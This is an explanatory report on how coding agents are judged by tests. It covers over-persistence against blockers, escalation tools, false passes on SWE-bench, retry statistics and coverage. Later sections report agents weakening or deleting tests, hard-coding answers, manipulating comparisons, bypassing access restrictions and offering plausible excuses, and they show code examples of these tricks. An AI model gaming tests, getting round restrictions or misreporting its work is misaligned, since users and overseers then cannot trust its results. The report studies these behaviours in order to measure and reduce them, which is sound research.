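
| Type of fault | Number of blockers | Example | Appropriate response |
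|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | 6 | The source files are read-only | Check for a permitted way round, then ask for help |
| Limit on testing | 3 | The agent can edit the code but can't read the tests | Save the patch and say that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | The environment rejects two commands, then recovers | Try again and carry on |
| Nothing to fix | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report this |

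Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps. For every blocker except the temporary faults, the researchers defined what an agent would need to see before it could reasonably conclude what was wrong. If the source files belong to the computer's administrator, for example, the agent must have had an edit refused and must also have either seen who owns the files or had an attempt to change their permissions refused. A program then found the step at which each run met the definition.

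With lasting barriers, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. Yet in 33.5% of the runs, they continued until they had used all 80 steps. Agents made an average of 39 more tool calls after collecting enough evidence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues call this over-persistence.

The rate varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the limit in 90% of these runs and Kimi K2.5 in 87%, while the two GPT-5.6 models never did. Ability to fix bugs doesn't explain these differences. Qwen3-Coder 30B, the weakest model on tasks without faults, reached the limit in fewer than 1% of its runs because it usually ended by submitting its work as unverified.

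Over-persistence can also be dangerous. In 3.8% of the runs with lasting barriers, the agent tried to get round an access restriction or tampered with the tests. In all of those runs, the agent made at least one such attempt after it had enough evidence to stop. The rate was 18% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for both Qwen models. These figures include attempts that the environment refused, so they don't measure how much damage the agents did.

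### An exit for "cannot be done"

A stopping criterion needs to let an agent end with "this cannot be done" as well as "done". Otherwise, an agent that can't legitimately make the tests pass has to keep working, make them pass improperly, or falsely claim success. Claude Code's `/goal` provides this option with its "impossible" verdict, as does OpenAI's advice that Codex should report an obstacle. A stop hook that requires passing tests has no such option unless its author adds one.

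Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested the idea by giving agents a tool for escalating problems to a person. Calling it ended the run and filed a ticket describing the fault, the evidence, what the agent had tried and what help it needed. The researchers paired runs with and without the tool on the same tasks and lasting barriers, and compared the pairs in which both runs had collected enough evidence. With the tool, the share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The average number of tool calls made after collecting that evidence fell from 39 to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe attempt after that point fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Part of that last drop may be because shorter runs leave less time for unsafe attempts.

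Agents without the tool could already stop honestly by submitting their work flagged as unverified, so the improvement didn't come from making it possible to stop. The new tool came with an instruction to hand over persistent faults, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Either way, many agents needed to be told that stopping without a finished repair was acceptable.

The tool introduced a smaller problem, in that agents sometimes gave up too early. In ten of 816 runs with a temporary fault in the environment, the agent escalated and left an empty patch, although its commands would have worked again after two failures. Nine of the ten runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra. An agent should therefore retry before it gives up, and the number of retries has to suit the kinds of fault that occur in practice.

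Some models mostly ignored the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in fewer than 20% of its blocked runs, so the researchers added a program that watched for combinations of errors that suggested it was blocked and reminded it to review what it could still do. They tested this on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with five lasting barriers, and a script repaired the environment whenever the agent escalated. With the reminders, the agent escalated in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%, and eventually solved 21.8% of tasks, up from 7.6%. On tasks without faults, it solved 49.0% with the program and 50.3% without it. The results don't rule out a real loss, but the program sent no reminders on those tasks, so chance is the more likely explanation.

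A useful handover also has to describe the current state of the work. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the eight models under test, also graded the tickets, and rated 74% of those from the main experiment as sufficient to act on. Nearly all named the fault and the help needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had finished or checked. GPT-5.6 Terra's own tickets got the highest rating, although it wasn't shown which model had written each one, and nobody has compared its ratings with human ones.

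The faults in ImpasseBench were artificial, and each had a known cause and a clear correct response. Real failures are often less clear-cut. A test might fail because of the patch, the environment or both, and the agent may never see evidence that shows which. So the 98.6% figure probably overstates how often an agent in ordinary use could know that it was stuck.

Sometimes an agent should change nothing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the human fix was already in place. The agents still changed working code in 35–65% of cases. The acceptance rule can't detect this mistake, because the fail-to-pass tests already pass before the agent starts and an unnecessary edit doesn't lower the score unless it breaks something.

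Telling agents to reproduce the bug first didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 65.5% of cases with that instruction and 65.0% without it, and GPT-5.4 mini got worse. Also telling them they could leave the code unchanged if there was nothing to fix raised the rates to 80.5% for Sonnet and 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. But the same wording made both models more likely to wrongly leave the code alone when an earlier patch had fixed the bug only partly or incorrectly. That rate rose from 71% to 81% for Sonnet and from 77% to 94% for GPT-5.4 mini.

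An exit therefore needs its own standard of evidence, just as "done" does. A user might add something like this to the stopping condition:

```text
If an error blocks the work, retry twice. If it persists and you have
no permitted way round it, stop and save your changes.
Report the failed command and its output, what you have finished,
what you could not test, and what a person must change.
If you think the bug is already fixed, show a run of the reported
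case and at least two related cases before leaving the code alone.
```

For the leap-year bug, the related cases might be 2000 and 2100. An agent that tried only 1900 would conclude that Patch C had already fixed everything.

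## How much does a passing suite prove?

A test suite checks a program on a finite list of inputs, but almost every program accepts far more inputs than anyone could list. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take roughly 10²² years. This is why testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970.

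In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out when a finite set of tests would prove a program correct. They started from a criterion for choosing tests, which many different sets of tests can satisfy. The criterion is reliable if either all of those sets pass or all of them expose a failure. It is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one of the sets exposes it. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a single passing set proves the program correct, because an error would make at least one set fail (validity) and therefore every set fail (reliability).

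The leap-year function shows how demanding these conditions are. Suppose the criterion is to test any years between 1901 and 2099. The original, faulty function gets all of them right, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is a leap year. Every set of tests therefore passes, which makes the criterion reliable but not valid.

A better criterion takes one year of each kind: not divisible by 4, divisible by 4 but not by 100, divisible by 100 but not by 400, and divisible by 400. For code that treats all years of one kind alike, this criterion is both reliable and valid, and four tests prove the function correct. But Patch C special-cases 1900, so it passes a set that contains 1900 and fails one that contains 1800. Whether four tests are enough therefore depends on the code, and a programmer who has read the code closely enough to know has already done most of a proof.

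Real suites leave similar gaps. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a programming contest problem in which a program had to remove neighbouring pairs from a list for the highest score. One candidate solution passed all the benchmark's tests but gave a wrong answer on another valid input, which a model had generated to tell the candidates apart.

### Where the right answers come from

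A test also needs an expected result. The source of that result is called an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a good one is called the oracle problem. For the leap-year function, anyone can look up the calendar rule, but most software has no oracle that easy to find.

Pass-to-pass tests use the program's earlier behaviour as their oracle, so if a test records an old mistake, correcting that mistake counts as a regression. SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests use the human fix as their oracle, and that fix often settles details that the issue left open. If an agent settles one of those details differently, nobody can tell from the issue alone which version is right.

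### What a clean run can bound

Tests on randomly chosen inputs can't prove a program correct, but they can put a limit on how often it fails. Suppose a program gives wrong results on a share θ of the inputs its users supply. If a tester draws n of those inputs at random, independently of each other, the chance that the program passes all n tests is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for θ gives

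θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 random tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on less than about 1% of inputs.

The original leap-year function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, or 0.75%, so a test of 300 random years would miss the bug about 10% of the time. A programmer who thinks of trying 2100 finds it with one test. Well-chosen tests can do much better than random ones, but the rule of three doesn't apply to them because it doesn't account for how well they were chosen. Fifty tests written by one person may all miss the same kind of bug.

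A bigger problem for coding agents is that the bound holds only if the program was fixed before the tester drew the tests. An agent that edits its code until the tests pass can end up with code that still often fails on other inputs. In the extreme case, a program that looks up the 300 expected answers in a table passes every test and may be wrong on every other input.

Choosing among many attempts has a similar effect, even if no attempt targets the tests. A program that fails on 2% of inputs has only a 0.2% chance of passing 300 random tests. But if 1,000 independently written programs with that failure rate are run against the same tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%.

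New tests restore the bound, which is a good reason to keep grading tests hidden. Hidden tests offer less protection each time the agent learns its result on them and tries again.

### Trying again until something passes

A loop that restarts the agent after every failure is easy to set up, and it raises the chance of getting a passing patch, including one that is wrong.

Suppose each attempt produces a correct patch with probability p and a false pass with probability q. Correct patches always pass the tests. With probability 1 − p − q the attempt fails and the loop starts afresh. Assume as well that the attempts are independent and that p and q stay the same. The loop accepts a wrong patch on the first attempt with probability q, on the second with probability (1 − p − q)q, and on the third with probability (1 − p − q)²q. Over an unlimited number of attempts, these add up to

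q + (1 − p − q)q + (1 − p − q)²q + … = q / (p + q).

With a limit of n attempts, the sum is q/(p + q) multiplied by 1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ, the chance that the loop accepts anything at all. Here are the results for p = q = 0.05:

| Outcome | One attempt | Up to fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The loop accepts a correct patch | 5% | 49.7% |
| The loop accepts a wrong patch | 5% | 49.7% |
| No patch passes | 90% | 0.5% |
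| Share of accepted patches that are wrong | 50% | 50% |

Half of accepted patches are wrong in both columns. But with one attempt the user usually learns that the agent has failed, while with fifty the user almost always receives a patch. To make 95% of accepted patches correct without improving the agent, the tests would have to cut q from 5% to about 0.26%.

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that misreads an issue once is likely to misread it the same way again, and some tasks are too hard for it. Second attempts rarely succeeded in Yang and colleagues' recordings. Attempts are even less independent when an agent reads the failure message and edits its previous patch, because it is then working towards those particular tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replaces the independence assumption with a model that allows for correlated errors between different generators and between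 repeated calls to the same checker.

When tasks vary in difficulty, late passes are less trustworthy than early ones. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes the tests. The chance of producing a correct patch that passes is 50% for the easy half of the tasks and 1% for the hard half. Of the patches that pass on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. By the tenth attempt, the agent has finished nearly all the easy tasks, and 82% of passing patches are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern for mathematical problems. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted, and the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts the model had needed.

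Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on code using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems that also have extended versions with many more tests. For each HumanEval problem, they collected at least 200 solutions per model. They accepted the solutions that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check which of those were correct.

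A larger share of weaker models' accepted solutions were false passes, which limits how much retrying can help them. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted solutions are, the weak model cannot catch up by retrying. Several models in the study could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o for this reason. False passes also followed naming and layout instructions less well than correct solutions did.

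Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty between 0 and 8, and treated computing time as free. The best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, so the user would be better off not running the model. The example with easy and hard tasks shows why the best number is finite. If the penalty for a wrong patch equals the value of a correct one, the first four attempts help on average and the fifth does harm, because by then most of the remaining tasks are hard.

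These models are now old, and the problems were single functions, often with poor tests. An agent working in a large repository will have different values of p and q. But whenever q is above zero, retrying can improve results only up to a limit. A user who loops an agent until the tests pass should at least record the number of attempts.

### Program repair before language models

Researchers met the same problem in automated program repair, which aimed to fix bugs by machine well before language models could write useful code. A typical system of the early 2010s made small mechanical changes to a program, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere, ran the test suite after each change, and reported any version that passed.

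*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) summarises earlier studies in which people read patches that had passed their tests. Qi and colleagues (2015) found that most of these patches amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. If a test fails because some code crashes, deleting that code makes the test pass, and no other test fails unless it uses the deleted code. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the systems they had examined. Martinez and colleagues (2015) read 84 passing patches for a collection of Java bugs and judged 11 of them correct.

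Smith and colleagues (2015) gave program repair systems one test suite and judged the resulting patches with a second suite that the systems couldn't use. Patches that passed the first often failed the second. The researchers called this overfitting, the statistical term for when a model fits the data used to build it much better than it fits new data.

These systems could run the tests that decided whether they had succeeded, as an agent in a stop-hook loop can. On SWE-bench, an agent can't adjust its patch to the hidden tests, and Wang and colleagues point out that the older findings may therefore not carry over. A false pass on SWE-bench usually means that the tests had a gap and an ordinary mistake fell into it. (Agents that set out to exploit visible tests are a separate problem.)

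### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

Three groups have measured how often this happens, and their answers differ a good deal.

In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues examined 251 GPT-4 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the human fix. They judged 78 of them, or 31%, to be incorrect, incomplete or in the wrong part of the code, and blamed weak tests for letting them through. Another 82 patches solved tasks in which the issue or its comments spelled out the solution. Those patches are weak evidence of GPT-4's ability, but they aren't false passes, because a copied fix can still be right.

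The study's best-known result is the drop in GPT-4's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. The drop overstates the problem of false passes, since the lower figure excludes both groups, as well as 35 patches the researchers had already set aside because they couldn't confirm a pass from the logs.

Judging a patch by how far it differs from the human fix is also risky. One patch judged incorrect was meant to let a program step backwards through an ordered set, which the code stores as a dictionary of keys and values. The objection was that the patch reverses only the keys, whereas the human fix reverses the whole dictionary. But in Python, stepping through a reversed dictionary yields only its keys, so the two may well behave identically.

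Yu and colleagues automated the comparison. They had GPT-4o read the issue, find places the existing tests seemed to cover poorly, and write new tests, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. They then ran the new tests on the human fix and on each agent's patch. Wherever the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether a gap in the original tests was the cause. This is how they found the seaborn patch that crashes when only x has missing values.

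"UTBoost: Rigorous Evaluation of Coding Agents on SWE-Bench" found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Of these, 26 were in SWE-bench Verified, even though three developers had reviewed each task there. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of those patches were wrong.

The grading program also had faults. It read test names from the printed log, and when Django, a framework for building websites, printed a test's name and description on separate lines, it recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name. Correcting the log reader changed 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified from passes to failures. Counting both causes, Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches marked as passes across two versions of the benchmark.

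SWE-bench Verified accounted for 169 of the wrong patches, spread over 45 agents, so the average agent lost fewer than four patches out of 500, or under one percentage point. These small losses still changed 24% of the rankings because the leading agents' scores were so close. The first-place agent fell from 55% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied. These counts are minimums, because the method finds an error only if GPT-4o writes a test that exposes it.

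Wang and colleagues studied fewer agents in much more depth. They took all 877 passing patches that three agents from late 2024 had produced for SWE-bench Verified, and first ran every test file in the repository, not just those that SWE-bench uses. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the human fix passes, and the agents' scores fell by 4.5 points on average. The researchers excluded tests of coding style and reran the relevant tests 20 times to rule out unstable ones. Anyone who runs an agent on a project with a working suite can make the same check with some extra computing time.

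PatchDiff is a tool that prompts a model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, so the researchers studied 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They found 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because neither the issue nor the repository specified how the program should behave. Scaling the 22 up to all 260, and adding 23 wrong patches that only the full suite had caught, gives about 97 wrong patches, or 11% of all passes. The study reports this figure, which treats every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

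Half of the 22 wrong patches passed even the full suite. One of the 22 was for sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that creating a point with a certain setting switched off produced an error about imaginary coordinates, although the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary coordinates, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off. That removed the false error, but the library would then also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

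The 11% estimate is probably the most useful of the three for SWE-bench Verified, because it draws on several kinds of check and allows for different but acceptable patches. But it describes agents that solved between 53% and 62% of the tasks. Agents have become much stronger, and nobody has repeated the full procedure on recent ones.

Better methods won't remove all the doubt, because people disagree about what counts as wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. Two families of models looked for wrong patches that had passed the tests, and the audit counted only those it could confirm with a counterexample. Two of the researchers then judged 15 of these patches without knowing the verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12.

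### Correct patches that fail

Companies that build models have focused more on false rejections, because these make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of the 138 tasks reviewed. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

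OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. That selection is bound to favour tasks with unfair tests, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the benchmark as a whole. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, mentions an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The audit is also a poor guide to false passes, because o3 would usually have solved tasks with weak tests, which would have kept them out of the audit.

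In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail of the human solution. In one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks of this kind from the original benchmark, and OpenAI's developers had reviewed every task that went into SWE-bench Verified, but neither group removed this one.

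In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. For example, a pull request to sympy had fixed three separate bugs in one function, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

A model that solved every sound task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. But models sometimes pass tests that look impossible, which OpenAI attributes to their having seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django setting named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from Django's later history and guessed that the hidden tests would check for it.

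OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately.

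The review led by AI agents classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken, while the engineers classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts exclude any broken tasks it missed.

The reviewers disagreed most about tests that cover too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. A false pass is harder to notice than a false rejection because there is no failing test to prompt anyone to look.

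The best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, at most 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 points of that score must come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 14.4 points do. Some of these passes may be correct solutions that happened to match strict tests, and others may be incomplete work that passed weak tests.

People who write new tests make similar mistakes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes the audit of a new suite for grading agents that rebuild old software. The audit found 28 faults, of which 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false passes. The researchers had first blamed the model for 27 of the 28. The audit may have undercounted false passes, because researchers have more reason to investigate a surprising failure than an expected success.

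The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Stroebl and colleagues regard false rejections as the lesser problem when retries take few resources, because another correct attempt may pass. Retrying doesn't help when the test requires a function name that nobody has mentioned.

### Whether the tests run the new code

A test can't catch an error in a line of code that it never runs. One of the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues found tries to handle an error type called `SympifyError`, but the file never defines that name. No test reached that line, which would have crashed the program.

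Coverage measures this. Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that run at least once during the tests. For a single change, diff coverage is more informative:

diff coverage = added lines that ran / (added lines that ran + added lines that did not run).

If an agent adds 40 executable lines and the tests run 30 of them, diff coverage is 75%. The suite could pass with almost anything in the other ten lines.

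*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) draws on 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code. Of those that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed its tests. For merged pull requests in projects they could build, the researchers ran the whole test suite and recorded which of the agent's lines it executed. If the agent had also changed tests, they ran the suite again without those changes.

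| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| Share of added lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Diff coverage of the median pull request, existing tests only | 71.1% | 0% |
| Pull requests that changed both code and tests | 64 | 605 |
| Their average diff coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Their average diff coverage with the agent's test changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
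| Share of them in which the agent's test changes raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the agent's new lines, so passing them was no direct evidence that those lines worked. The tests also missed most of the added error-handling lines, 86% in Java and 81% in Python.

The agents' own tests raised coverage less often than one might hope. Of the Java pull requests that showed no improvement, 42% already had full coverage, so they had nothing to gain. Only 8% of the Python ones were already fully covered, and about three-quarters added tests that did not raise coverage of the lines the agent wrote.

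The Python figures may be too low. The suites also missed 58% of the import lines that agents had added. Import lines are usually at the top of a file and run as soon as anything loads it, so in many cases no test can have loaded the file. Some of those files probably had no tests, but part of a suite may also have failed to run in the researchers' environment, which would look the same in the coverage data.

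Low coverage isn't unique to agents either. In *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), Milanese, Salzano and colleagues compared 18,375 pull requests that involved an agent with 95,759 that showed no sign of one, all merged into the same 391 Java projects. In the 95 projects they could build, they detected no difference in how well the tests covered changes to the program. Pull requests with an agent were somewhat more likely to change tests than human ones of the same size in the same project. Those with an agent added tests more often and modified or deleted existing tests less often.

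That preference for adding tests may leave outdated tests in the suite. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study by Shang and colleagues (2026), in which Claude Code, Codex and a third agent repaired failing tests but did worst on passing tests that did not check the program's new behaviour. An agent that works from failure messages gets no prompt to update such a test.

Even full coverage shows only that every line ran. A single test for the year 2023 runs every line of the original leap-year function and passes despite the bug. A test might also run the code without checking the result. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns that developers often take passing unit tests as proof that incorrect code would have failed. It calls this assumption especially risky when the same agent writes the code and the tests and judges the outcome.

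An agent that writes both the code and the tests also decides which answers count as correct. If it wrongly treats every century year as a non-leap year, it will write a function that returns "false" for 2000 and a test that expects "false" for 2000. The test will run every line of the function and pass. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* recommends breaking the code on purpose to see whether a test fails, but that wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the test would fail when the code was broken. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the expected answer with the calendar rule.

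## How do agents pass tests without doing the task?

An agent that gets the calendar rule wrong in both its code and its tests has made a mistake rather than gamed the tests. The main ways of gaming tests differ in what the agent manipulates.

| What the agent manipulates | Example | Is the program correct afterwards? | Does protecting the test files stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests | Deleting, skipping or weakening a failing test | Only if the test was wrong | Yes |
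| The program | Hard-coding the answers for the tested inputs | For the tested inputs | No |
| The comparison or the test runner | Making every comparison succeed | Usually not | No |
| The source of the answer | Copying a published fix | Often | No |

### Changing the tests or the program

Take the original leap-year function and the test that exposes its bug:

```python
def test_1900():
    assert is_leap(1900) == False
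```

An agent can make the failure disappear by deleting this test or marking it as one to skip. It can also weaken the test:

```python
def test_1900():
    assert is_leap(1900) in (True, False)
```

This version passes whichever answer the function gives. A reviewer skimming a long patch could easily take it for a real check.

If the agent leaves the tests alone, it can fit the program to them. Patch C did this for one year, and a more extreme patch does it for all three:

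```python
def is_leap(year):
    answers = {1900: False, 2023: False, 2024: True}
    return answers[year]
```

The function now passes every test and crashes on every other year.

### Changing the comparison or looking up the answer

A test compares the program's result with an expected value, and an agent can interfere with that comparison. For instance, it can make the program return an object that counts as equal to anything. An agent can also tamper with the test runner, the software that runs the tests and reports the results, so that it always reports a pass.

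Looking up the answer is different because it can produce a good patch. Many benchmark tasks come from public projects, so the human fix is often online or in the project's later history. A user who wants a bug fixed may be glad that the agent found a published fix. But a benchmark score is supposed to show whether the agent can work out the fix itself.

Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own models, compared models' scores on a standard setup with their scores on a stricter one that limited access to known fixes. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the study's largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, which makes it harder to dismiss the results as an attack on competitors.

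*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes another part of Cursor's study. A model audited 731 Opus 4.8 runs on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. The agent might have solved some of those tasks without looking up the answer.

### Tests that contradict the task

It is hard to count gaming on an ordinary benchmark because somebody has to read each passing patch and decide how it passed. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by altering tests so that they contradict the task description. A correct program then fails, and the researchers count any pass as cheating. (Carlini also ran the C compiler project.)

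Each task has two versions. In the leap-year example, the "one-off" version would change a single expected answer, so that the code must return "true" for 2023 to pass. The "conflicting" version would keep the original check and add its opposite, so that the code must return both "true" and "false" for 2023.

The tasks were 103 hard programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the repository tasks, the researchers ran these tests on the human fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any task where either one passed. They didn't do this for the contest problems, which had no standard solutions.

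In the main experiments, the prompt told agents to follow the description, leave the tests unmodified, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed. On the repository tasks they could also edit the test files, as most agents can in real projects.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%, and the average across all the models was 38%. Rates were much lower on the contest problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off versions. This may be partly because agents had no tools there and so couldn't edit the tests.

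The models also differed in how they cheated. On the conflicting repository tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in over 79% of the cases the researchers classified. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, manipulated comparisons, and wrote programs that counted earlier calls to give different outputs for the same input. Each of these methods made up more than 14% of their cases.

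Agents cheated more often on the altered versions of easy tasks than on the altered versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated codebase before it can cheat.

### Newer models

Those models all date from 2025, and their rates are out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes a similar evaluation. According to *Reward Hacking*, a page of third-party notes on the card, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

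These figures may not be comparable with those from ImpossibleBench. Zhong and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't disclose how it built or scored the impossible tasks in an earlier card. The 2026 rates still show that the behaviour persisted, even in a model that did better than its predecessors.

It isn't clear whether more capable models game tests more often. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cursor also found more gaming in newer models, but not in the GPT family. Rogero cites SpecBench, a benchmark on which more capable models gamed tests less often.

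### What reduces cheating

Zhong and colleagues varied the conditions to see which ones mattered. This table gives cheating rates on the conflicting versions of the tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Contest | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | Contest | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt | Repository | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | Repository | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
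| Option to hand the task to a person | Repository | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | Repository | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | Repository | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

Under the loosest prompt, the agent had to follow the specification and pass all tests without changing them. Under the strictest, it had to stop if the tests were flawed and not adapt the code to fit them. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original contest problems, so the stricter wording seems to do little harm there.

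A general plea for honesty may be much less effective than ImpossibleBench's strict prompt. Rogero reproduces a 2025 experiment by METR in which the original prompt led to reward hacking in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. The comparison isn't clean, since the models and tasks were different from ImpossibleBench's. The strict prompt probably worked better because it named the problem and gave the agent something else to do.

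Agents could hand over the task by submitting a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. It also slightly lowered performance on the original tasks, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on work they could have finished.

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks, as one would expect if the tests contain details that the issue leaves out. Making the tests read-only preserved legitimate performance and stopped agents from passing by editing them. This worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but agents can still hard-code answers or manipulate comparisons. Users who run agents against visible tests should therefore protect the test files and give the agent a way to stop.

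The researchers also asked two Claude models to look for cheating in records of the runs. The models caught 86–89% of it on the contest problems. On the repository tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Some of the cases they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

### Could the agent be obeying in good faith?

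An agent in ImpossibleBench gets instructions that contradict the tests, and it may sincerely conclude that the tests show what the developer wants. Tests in real projects often settle details that the issue leaves open, like the warning text in the scikit-learn task, and following those tests is part of the agent's job.

Some of the results support this reading. An instruction to stop cut GPT-5's rate on the contest problems from 92% to 1%, which would be unlikely if the model passed tests regardless of its instructions. Under the loosest prompt, an agent that passed the tests was also following half of its instructions.

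The issue in one Django task called for replacing two outdated option names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority over its replacement when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and explained that it was preserving compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model invented this excuse or misunderstood the task.

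Some passes may not violate the specification. In one of the researchers' example tasks, a user of astropy, an astronomy library, wants an error message to name the missing attribute instead of the property that tried to use it. The conflicting tests require the message to contain both names. A message that named the missing attribute and mentioned where the program had looked for it would pass the tests and arguably resolve the issue. The researchers' quality check wouldn't detect this, because it only confirmed that the human fix and the unrepaired code failed the tests.

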